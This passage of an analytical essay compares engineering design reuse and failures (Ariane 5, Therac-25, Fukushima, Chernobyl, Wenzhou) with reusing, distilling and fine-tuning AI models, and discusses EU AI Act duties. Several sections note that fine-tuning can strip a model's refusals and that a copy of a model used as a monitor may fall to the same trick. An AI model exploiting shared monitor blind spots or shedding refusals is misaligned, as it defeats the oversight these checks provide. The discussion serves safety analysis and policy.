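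France's independent design introduced a new fault. In May 1998, Civaux 1, another N4 reactor, leaked cooling water from a pipe that had cracked where hot and cold water mixed. That cooling system had a new layout, and EDF had to modify it at all four N4 reactors. French engineers were in a good position to investigate because the design was their own.

A company that understands a design can still face a dispute over who owns it. Westinghouse, which had acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear technology, sued Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power in 2022, claiming that the APR1400 reactor contained technology it controlled. The companies settled in January 2025, almost four decades after Korean engineers began working on reactor design.

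### Whether imitation has become harder

These designs date from decades when machines were simpler. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that growing complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to imitate. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets. Gilli and Gilli think a country needs an advanced industry of its own before it can make use of what it copies, so latecomers no longer have the advantage in complex weapons that many scholars had assumed they get from using the leader's research for free.

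In The Diplomat's 2019 interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gillis say the tacit part of this knowledge is now spread across so many people that stealing blueprints or kidnapping one key engineer would not be enough. Small faults are another obstacle. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. That rate would mean 5,900 defects per million lines, and a modern fighter has several million lines.

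*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) says that a 0.1 percent probability of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force flying 100 sorties a day would have an engine failure about every ten days. A copied engine could therefore pass many test flights and still be far too dangerous to use. For the same statistical reason, passing a set of tests is weak evidence that an AI model has no rare faults.

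In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, who studies military technology, offered other explanations for the gap. Export controls stop companies and third countries from selling technology to China, and intellectual property law limits its access to important industrial processes. He also thought the Gillis had paid too little attention to the arms trade, through which countries obtain weapons without copying them. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate in an academic journal with *Correspondence* (2019).

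Farley's objection matters for the comparison with AI because a permissive licence could remove much of a legal or contractual barrier at once, but if the main barrier is complexity, permission helps only those who can already do most of the work. Both barriers probably mattered for fighters. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service with Russian engines, and later aircraft have Chinese ones. This suggests that even a very difficult technology can be learned with enough time and money, although it does not show that the Chinese engines are as reliable as American ones.

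### Why model weights are different

Copying a model's weights involves none of the manufacturing problems in these cases, such as substituting metals or meeting tolerances. A builder can use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that the copy matches the published original. Running a large model efficiently still takes skill, and some hosting companies have served altered versions of Llama, but a competent engineer can often get an open-weight model working within a day.

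That ease removes one of the ways copiers used to learn. Tupolev's engineers had to work out what load each panel carried because they could not obtain the right sheet metal. Someone who downloads 20 billion parameters does not have to ask what any of them is for, and examining them would not help much. An engineer can work out an aircraft panel's purpose from its position and the laws of physics, but a single parameter usually has no separate purpose that anyone can name. The owner of an exact copy of a model may therefore have less know-why than the Soviet engineers gained from copying a bomber imperfectly.

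Unlicensed distillation is closer to the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber. The copier has to train the student model and learns something from failed runs. But the Soviet engineers could inspect every part of the B-29, including those it rarely used, while someone who distils a model sees only its responses to the prompts used.

In other ways, a builder is better off than a copier of aircraft. It can run a model a million times, changing one thing at a time, without risking anyone's life. It can also keep an unchanged copy for comparison, as the Soviet engineers did with their third B-29, but at almost no cost. AI researchers publish widely and take some tacit knowledge with them when they move between companies. In a year of experiments, a builder could probably learn more about an open-weight model than Tupolev's bureau could learn about the B-29 in the same time, except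 perhaps about faults that only a rare trigger sets off.

Know-why is also more limited in AI. Reactor engineers can often calculate what will happen when a pump stops, but AI developers cannot calculate how a model will respond to a new kind of request. Like the laser laboratories, the original developer has experience, records of what it tried, and some theories that may contradict each other.

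### South Korea's contest for a national AI model

South Korea has recently tried to decide when an AI model counts as a national design. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), the government launched a contest in June 2025 to develop models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the leading frontier models. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research.

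In the first round, the science ministry eliminated NC AI for weak performance and Naver Cloud for depending too much on foreign technology. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that Naver had scored well but used a vision encoder with trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts images into a form that the rest of the model can process. The ministry accepted that developers commonly use open-source parts, but it wanted them to reset and retrain the weights. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called this "the minimum condition for independence".

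Naver replied that it had built the model's architecture and inference engine itself and could replace the encoder with its own at any time. Cho Kyung-hyun, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision regrettable and argued that the strength of AI lies in combining different parts. Lee Kyoung-jun of Kyung Hee University was more sympathetic to the ministry. He focused on whether legal or proprietary limits could prevent Korea from using the model independently. Some observers suspected that an American encoder would have attracted less scrutiny than a Chinese one.

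Under the ministry's rule, a team can use a published architecture but must train all the weights itself for its model to count as original. One set of borrowed weights disqualifies a model, even if the team designed the architecture. The rule makes some sense for a company trying to understand failures, because a team that trains the weights has the data, the snapshots and a record of failed runs. With a borrowed encoder, Naver would have lacked these for one part of its model. If the encoder misread certain images, Naver could have found the fault by testing but would have had to guess at the cause.

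Such records can also settle disputes about where a model came from, because a company that had merely altered a downloaded model could not easily produce them. In January 2026 the head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open model was derived from a Chinese one. Upstage presented its training records publicly in response, and he later apologised.

However, The Korea Herald reports arguments for independence based on control, foreign licences and national strategy, and does not mention safety as a reason for the rule. The other measures of success were mostly about ability. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that LG came first, with the highest scores on reasoning benchmarks and in expert and user evaluations. SK Telecom's model was notable for its size of 519 billion parameters. None of this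 shows whether the teams that trained everything themselves knew more about how their models fail than Naver did.

The later rounds did not settle that question either. None of the eliminated companies applied when the ministry first offered a second chance, and the start-up Motif Technologies eventually took the extra place. The ministry eliminated Motif in August despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The three remaining teams are in a third evaluation, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

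The government now plans to spend 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on a separate frontier project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 Nvidia processors and 800 billion won is for training data. Experience running large training projects could be as useful to Korea as its work with American reactor designers was, but a team does not gain that experience just by having processors and data.

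The ministry could test whether training a model from scratch gives a team more safety knowledge by planting the same kinds of fault in two models, one that a team had trained from scratch and one that a similar team had adapted from open weights. It could then measure how many faults each team found, how long each took to trace the causes, and whether the corrections lasted through further training. If the team with the adapted model did equally well, that would be good evidence that Naver's borrowed encoder mattered more for Korea's independence than for the safety of Naver's product.

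## Accidents in which design assumptions were lost

Until someone runs an experiment like that, accident inquiries offer some of the best evidence of what happens when engineers build on a design they don't fully understand. Every design depends on assumptions, such as a rocket's top speed or the height of the largest wave. It may work for years while those assumptions hold, then fail when conditions change. Ariane 5, the Therac-25 and Fukushima Daiichi are common examples involving a reused or imported design. Chernobyl and the Wenzhou train collision are useful comparisons because the equipment at fault was designed domestically.

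### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course and broke up on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its guidance unit, which measures where the rocket is pointing and how it is moving, was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4, an older rocket that was still flying. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the main unit and its backup both shut down because a number in their software grew too large.

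The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If, to take an invented figure, the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, the limit would have seemed safe, at more than three times that peak. But if the value rose in proportion to velocity, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

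When the conversion failed, the unit's computer stopped, as its specification required. The backup ran the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then received a diagnostic code from the failed unit, treated it as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

The calculation had no purpose during flight. It helped to align the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project partners kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Based on the times in the board's report, the calculation would have ended about ten seconds after it caused the loss of the rocket.

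Engineers had identified seven variables that might not fit their format and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no explanation of this choice in the program itself. It concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it.

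The partners knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory but agreed to leave it out of the guidance unit's requirements. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

The board blamed errors in specification and design, along with inadequate analysis and testing. The partners had planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully tested. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw a clear risk in relying on separate tests or on earlier use in Ariane 4. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

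### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

Before the Therac-25, AECL developed the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with the French company CGR. The Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that could stop a dangerous beam despite a software error. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on the computer. It also reused some of the earlier software.

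The machine could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or make X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed part of the correction, and the patient received the strong beam directly. Three weeks later, the same thing happened to a second patient. Both patients died.

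The Therac-20 had a related fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that its fuses often blew when new students were learning to use it. After hearing about the Texas accidents, he found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the settings in unusual ways. A fault like this could kill a patient on the Therac-25, but it had been only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the hardware had shut off the beam each time.

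The hidden assumption was that something outside the software would stop a dangerous beam, and people can't easily document an assumption they haven't noticed. The Therac-20's good record was evidence that the software and hardware were safe together, but weak evidence that the software was safe alone. AECL was also unclear about what it had reused. Leveson writes that its quality assurance manager apparently did not know the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until after the related fault was discovered.

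According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, AECL's first safety analysis of the machine left out the software. When problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware.

Reuse only partly explains these accidents. In the January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, the Therac-25 software used a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and zero meant a safety check was unnecessary. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped the check. A careful review might have caught this coding error, whoever had written the code. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a condition that nobody considered. Ariane 5 fits that more common pattern.

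Their account can't be compared with official findings because, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson also says that some information about how AECL developed and managed the software is missing. The US Food and Drug Administration did require AECL to correct the machine, and the final changes included an independent hardware shutdown.

### Fukushima Daiichi

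On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami then flooded most of its emergency power equipment, and fuel melted in three reactors. General Electric had built the first two units for the Japanese utility TEPCO under turnkey contracts, so GE was responsible for design and construction, and TEPCO only had to operate the finished plant.

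The Asahi Shimbun's *Fukushima's emergency power failure traced to U.S. design* attributes the loss of power to the plant's American design. According to the newspaper, American designers put the emergency generators underground to protect them from tornadoes and hurricanes, having considered winds of 360 kilometres per hour that could hurl an uprooted tree through a wall. Generators in a basement are sheltered from such winds but more vulnerable to flooding.

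The claim plausibly explains where the layout came from. Toshiba and Hitachi, the main contractors for Units 3 to 5, followed the same basic plan. Yukiteru Naka, a former GE employee who worked on three of the reactors, told The Japan Times (2011) that he and many colleagues had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the generators and batteries were still in the basements of the turbine buildings.

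It is much weaker as an explanation of the accident. In 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres. Whoever had chosen the layout, the company had several years to protect the plant after learning that the original tsunami assumption might be wrong.

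The generators' location was only part of the problem. Most of them needed seawater for cooling, and the tsunami wrecked the pumps on the shore. In the 1990s TEPCO had added air-cooled generators above the basements for Units 2, 4 and 6, which shows it could depart from the American layout. The new generators for Units 2 and 4 stayed dry but were useless because their electrical switchboards were in flooded basements. According to the American Nuclear Society, one air-cooled generator survived and supplied enough power to cool Units 5 and 6.

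The American Nuclear Society's figures also allow a comparison with Onagawa, another Japanese plant, whose oldest reactor is the same general type as those at Fukushima. A tsunami of about 13 metres struck Onagawa, but the main site stood at 13.8 metres and the reactors shut down safely. At Fukushima, the wave reached 14 to 15 metres at Units 5 and 6, which stood at 13 metres, and the older units were three metres lower. The height of the site probably mattered more than the nationality of the reactor's designer.

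In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France, whose reactors descend from the Westinghouse licence. The French operator learned that its site needed better protection, even though the reactor design was imported. Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that European countries significantly improved their plants' defences after the flood, and that Japanese operators knew about this. It argues that TEPCO could and should have done the same.

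### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet type. Its designers, operators and regulators all worked in the same country, so no foreign licence limited what they could tell each other. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted that account at first, but in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) it revised its view and put more weight on faults in the design.

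One of these was in the control rods. The rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them into the reactor should slow the chain reaction. Each had a length of graphite below it to keep out water, which absorbs neutrons better than graphite does. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom.

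The rods took 18 seconds to travel the full 7 metres. At a steady speed, the first 1.25 metres would take

(1.25 / 7) × 18 ≈ 3.2 seconds

An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power in the lower part of the reactor for the first few seconds. The effect mattered most when many rods were fully raised, but many people apparently believed those conditions would never occur. During a test on the night of the accident, the operators raised almost all of the rods.

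Engineers had observed the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* reports that tests in December 1983 also documented it at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published an unofficial translation of a letter that mentions slightly smaller effects at Units 3 and 4.

The RBMK's chief designer warned other plants with this type of reactor about the effect and said that design changes would follow. His organisation also said that it intended to restrict how many rods operators could fully withdraw. But he did not make the design changes, the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended, and the advisory group concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Chernobyl therefore fits poorly with the view that builders mainly need more information from the original designer,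 because the information was sent and did not change what the operators were allowed to do.

Chernobyl's operators had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the reactor. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that breaking it made a runaway reaction more likely. The computer that calculated the rod equivalent was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. The plant's staff also didn't know what had happened, or why, in a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

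The advisory group did not excuse the operators, who had changed the test procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It could not establish what started the surge but judged that lowering the rods was probably a decisive factor.

After the Vienna meeting, some foreign analysts could not reproduce the surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for a missing mechanism and proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

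### The Wenzhou train collision

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the Chinese city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. China had expanded its railways very quickly, using a lot of imported technology. A Carnegie Endowment commentary that August (2011) argued that the country's ambition to adopt foreign technologies on a huge scale had outpaced its ability to run them safely. In an article on ChinaFile, Chinese expert Liu Youmei said of the imported train technology, "we don't understand the core technology".

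IEEE Spectrum, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hitachi had sold the Chinese company Hollysys parts for a system meant to prevent collisions, but had not supplied blueprints. An unnamed Hitachi executive called it a mystery how Hollysys could fit the parts into a larger safety system without knowing more about how they worked. A Hitachi spokesman said the company had explained the parts and believed Hollysys fully understood them. Hollysys maintained that its equipment had not caused the crash.

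The official report, published on December 28, found that the main technical fault was in the LKD2-T1, a signalling control system at Wenzhou South station that had serious design flaws. A Beijing research institute owned by China's state signalling company had developed the system (Han, 2012). The institute had not organised a formal development team or carried out a comprehensive assessment and tests. The Ministry of Railways then allowed the system to be installed before it had been sufficiently tested.

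Lightning had blown a fuse in the equipment. The system kept using the last information it had received, from when the track was empty, so it showed a green signal. Railway engineers have long followed the principle that a broken signal should show red. The Chinese designers did not need confidential information from a foreign supplier to know this, and a test with a blown fuse might well have revealed the problem.

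According to Railway Gazette, one train stopped because of the faulty signalling and did not appear on the control centre's display. A dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains during the storm, let a second train proceed on what looked like a clear line. The stopped train moved off after more than seven minutes and reappeared on the display, but the second train hit it less than a minute later.

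There are reasons to be cautious about the official account. The government was investigating its own ministry, and Railway Gazette noted that the report left out some technical details. Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* (2011) describes Chinese internet users who thought the government was still avoiding responsibility. But officials who wanted to protect China's reputation could have found it convenient to blame a Japanese component, and they blamed a state institute instead, which makes the finding more credible. According to Railway Gazette, the institute apologised within days of the crash. Poorly understood foreign parts may have been a real problem in China's railways, but the official evidence does not show that they caused this collision.

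### Why these accidents cannot show that copying is more dangerous

A list of accidents involving reused designs doesn't show how often reused designs fail. Most engineering involves some reuse, so most accidents would involve it even if reuse made products safer. The figures in this table are invented.

| Type of design | Products | Chance of an accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused | 900 | 1% | 9 |
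| Original | 100 | 2% | 2 |

Nine of the eleven accidents involve reused designs, although a reused design is half as likely to fail as an original one. Someone who reads only the accident reports would probably conclude that reused designs are more likely to fail. Comparing the risks also requires knowing how many designs of each kind worked safely, but safe products rarely lead to inquiries.

The choice of examples makes this worse. Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 are famous because they illustrate the danger of reusing software, so anyone looking for examples of that danger finds them first. The Ariane 4 flights on which the same guidance software worked get much less attention. New software for Ariane 5 would have avoided the old assumption about velocity, but it could have contained other mistakes that engineers had already fixed in the old version over years of flights.

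French reactors allow a rough comparison of actual accident rates between a domestic design and a licensed one. EDF ran six gas-cooled power reactors of French design for a total of about 120 reactor-years, and some fuel melted twice, at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980. Its 34 reactors of the licensed Westinghouse type, each of about 900 megawatts, have run for well over 1,000 reactor-years without a fuel melt. At the gas-cooled reactors' rate, one would expect more than 15. The comparison favours the licensed design, but it can't show that licensing made the difference, because the gas-cooled reactors were also an older technology and two events are too few for a reliable rate.

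None of these five accidents involved a company that copied a competitor's product without permission, so they can't show whether a licence makes a copy safer. AECL reused software from its own earlier machines, and the Ariane partners worked together on both rockets, so foreign origin can't be the main reason people lose track of assumptions. The assumptions behind the Ariane and Therac software were poorly recorded, and nobody checked them when conditions changed. At Fukushima and Chernobyl, the people responsible had been warned that an assumption might be wrong, so better records alone would not have been enough.

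### What carries over to AI models

The Ariane 5 failure is most like wrapping, because the partners put almost unchanged software into a new environment. A company might similarly take a model that the upstream developer tested mostly in short conversations and use it as an agent that works alone for hours. The model's parameters would stay the same, but the earlier tests would no longer match its use.

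The Therac-25 is closer to an open-weight model that a builder runs without external safeguards. A good safety record on the developer's hosted service reflects both the model and its filters, just as the Therac-20's record reflected both its software and its hardware. In Anthropic's browsing tests, Mythos 5 did far worse without safeguards than with them, so a builder that had seen only the result with safeguards could badly misjudge how the model performs without them.

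Replacement safeguards may also share the model's faults. Ariane 5's two guidance units ran the same software, so the value that stopped one also stopped the other. If each unit had instead failed independently and at random on one flight in 1,000, both would have failed on only one flight in a million. A builder that uses a second copy of its model to check the first can't count on independent failures either, because a trick that works on one copy may well work on the other. Leveson points out in *The Therac-25* that even in older kinds of machinery, software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

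Removing neutron absorbers from the Chernobyl reactor was partly like fine-tuning a model. The reactor's first load of fuel came with extra absorbers, which the designers allowed operators to remove as the fuel burned. The change was routine, but it made the reaction more likely to speed up when the cooling water turned to steam. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless task can also weaken its refusals without anyone noticing, even as the model gets better at the task. Unlike a company that fine-tunes a model, though, physicists could calculate the effect of removing the absorbers in advance.

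None of the five accidents closely resembles distillation, but a hypothetical version of the Ariane accident comes closer. Suppose a rival had recorded all the guidance unit's inputs and outputs on Ariane 4 flights and trained a student model to reproduce the outputs. The recordings would contain no horizontal bias above the limit, so the student's training data would not include the unit's response to one. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the student might shut down, give a wrong answer or happen to work. Nobody could tell which from the recordings, even if the student matched them all exactly.

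The Ariane fault was also much easier to explain than most faults in a language model. The inquiry board recovered both guidance units from the wreckage, read their memory, and reproduced the failure in a simulation. One sentence in the specification stating the largest horizontal bias the software could handle might have prevented the accident. The developer of a language model usually can't write such a sentence, because it doesn't know exactly which conditions will make the model stop behaving well. A builder can still test the actual component under the conditions it will meet in the new product, which the Ariane partners did not do.

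## Who is legally responsible

The Ariane partners worked on both rockets, so they could hardly dispute whose job it was to test the guidance unit. Responsibility for testing an AI model is often less clear, because one company knows most about how the model fails and another decides how to use it. Suppose a company downloads a model and fine-tunes it for a counselling app. The fine-tuning makes the model's replies to people in distress worse, and a user is harmed. The model's developer never saw the app, and the company didn't know that the developer had trained the model for such conversations.

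*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far each company can see along the chain. A builder usually knows its own supplier and customers but may not know who supplied the supplier. For example, an app maker who uses Apple's on-device model has no obvious way to find out what Google knows about Gemini's faults.

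Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were for someone earlier or later in the chain to answer. Engineers divide software into modules so that nobody has to understand all of it. This is efficient, but it gives everyone a reason to assume that someone else has checked for harm. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, though half of the builders in Gao and colleagues' study also relied on the model's developer to follow good safety practice.

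### What EU law entitles a builder to know

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", roughly the organisation that puts a model or system on the market under its own name. The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, separately from the AI systems that companies build with it.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which authorities can request, covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents of this second set, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the tools needed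 to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

Annex XII does not list test results or known failure modes, so an authority can obtain evaluations that the builder never sees. A builder could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations unless it is told about serious faults the developer has found, such as Mythos 5's weaker handling of conversations about suicide. But the Act protects trade secrets, and it is unclear how much detail a builder could insist on.

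Some builders have no right to these documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers of free and open-source models need not prepare either set unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use already makes a model transparent. That seems too generous for safety, since weights reveal little about the failures the developer saw, and open-weight model cards often lack detail.

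The exemption doesn't cover every model commonly called "open". A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users doesn't qualify, and Meta's Llama licences have included such a condition. A builder may therefore be entitled to more documentation under a more restrictive licence.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties with fines on August 2, 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that before August 2026, the Commission's AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

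### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

The European Commission considers a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to be the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is 10²⁵. A fine-tune of 10²² operations is only a thousandth of that, although it is a large job by most builders' standards. The Commission gives an approximate formula for the number of operations in training a language model,

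C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters, 10²² operations would cover about 17 billion tokens.

Under the same formula, ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the line. P is the same before and after fine-tuning, so a builder that trains all the parameters crosses the line only if it uses a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the line at 5 trillion. The harmless database examples that weakened this model's refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiments probably came to well under a billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of the amount needed for the builder to count as a new provider.

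The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its compute threshold and describes it as primarily forward-looking. The threshold is easy to check and spares thousands of small companies from paperwork. It also gives a reasonable idea of how much new ability a model might have gained, but it is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because a small amount of training can remove those refusals.

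The broader test might cover some of these cases. If someone deliberately removes a frontier model's refusals, the Commission could argue that this significantly changes the model's systemic risk, even if it took little computing. A builder that weakens the refusals by accident would have no reason to think the test applied. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Hacker and a co-author, in *Computer Law & Security Review*, call the legal implications of modifying these models "highly uncertain".

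Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the Commission provides a substitute threshold for builders that don't know the figure and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A builder that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations on the model in the first example would stay below the threshold if it knew the original figure. Without that figure, it would exceed the substitute threshold and be in a stricter legal position, even though it knows less about the model.

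It is also unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a provider's service. The Commission wants to decide this case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. That suggests the modifier is the company hosting the model, which runs the training and keeps the result. But the customer chose the training examples and may be the only one who knows what the product is for.

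A builder that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the builder also takes on the heavier duties, such as notifying the Commission and assessing the risks. The one-third threshold does not apply when the original developer updates its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, advises original providers to consider adding terms about modifications to their licence agreements, such as a duty to report how the modified model performs. Such terms could give original providers information that the Act does not require builders to share with them.

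### How the rules treat a distilled model

The guidelines do not explicitly state whether a distilled model counts as a new model or as a modification of its teacher. If it counted as a modification, the teacher's developer would, oddly, remain the provider of a small student model it had never seen and perhaps never permitted, because training the student would take far less than a third of the compute used to train the teacher. The more sensible reading is that a company that trains a student from scratch is the provider of a new model. Under that reading, Apple rather than Google would be responsible for the models Apple trained on Gemini's outputs, at least if Apple trained them from its own starting models.

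The new provider's duties depend partly on how much compute counts toward the student model. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including answers the company later discards.

Suppose a student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ operations. Generating text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it, so if a teacher with a trillion parameters wrote 160 billion of those tokens, its answers would add

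2 × 10¹² × 1.6 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

The total is about 9 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, even if the teacher was well above it. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds. An unlicensed copier would struggle to calculate this total accurately, because it usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has.

The result is different when the student starts as someone else's open-weight model. DeepSeek made its Llama versions of R1 by training Meta's models on about 800,000 examples, which took far less than a third of Meta's training compute. By the compute criterion alone, Meta would still be the provider, even though CrowdStrike found R1's political biases in one of these students. Under the broader test, the large gain in reasoning would be a good argument for treating DeepSeek as the provider. Neither the compute used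 nor the gain in reasoning shows whether the student kept its teacher's safety behaviour.

### When the use is high-risk

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one.

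*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the chatbot for, even though it has not changed any of the model's parameters. This rule covers products built on an unmodified model, which the compute criterion misses, and it puts the duty on the party that chose the use.

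Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly forbidding others to turn its system into a high-risk one, which takes only a sentence in the terms of use. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance each supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Builders could use these contracts to get what Annex XII leaves out, though small builders have little bargaining power with large suppliers.

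Ordinary office use is harder to classify. In another of Schnurr's examples, staff in a personnel department rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills. It is unclear whether this makes their employer a provider. He warns that a low threshold could turn many companies that merely use AI into providers of high-risk systems. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold, are among the supporters of the series that includes his paper, but the difficulty he describes is real. Agents complicate this further because they might start screening candidates as part of a larger task without anyone having chosen that use.

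Whether a modification is substantial depends largely on what the original provider planned for in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. A provider that describes a wide range of future changes in the assessment can make many of them later without repeating it. Schnurr asks what happens when the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the language model inside it with a newer version that changes the tool's accuracy. The retailer using the tool might notice only a change in which applicants get interviews.

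He also describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it, and the estimates improve. But the alarm system was set up for the old estimates, so it may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it. Each provider could follow the rules for its own system while the combination became more dangerous.

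None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the starting dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

### Compensation after harm

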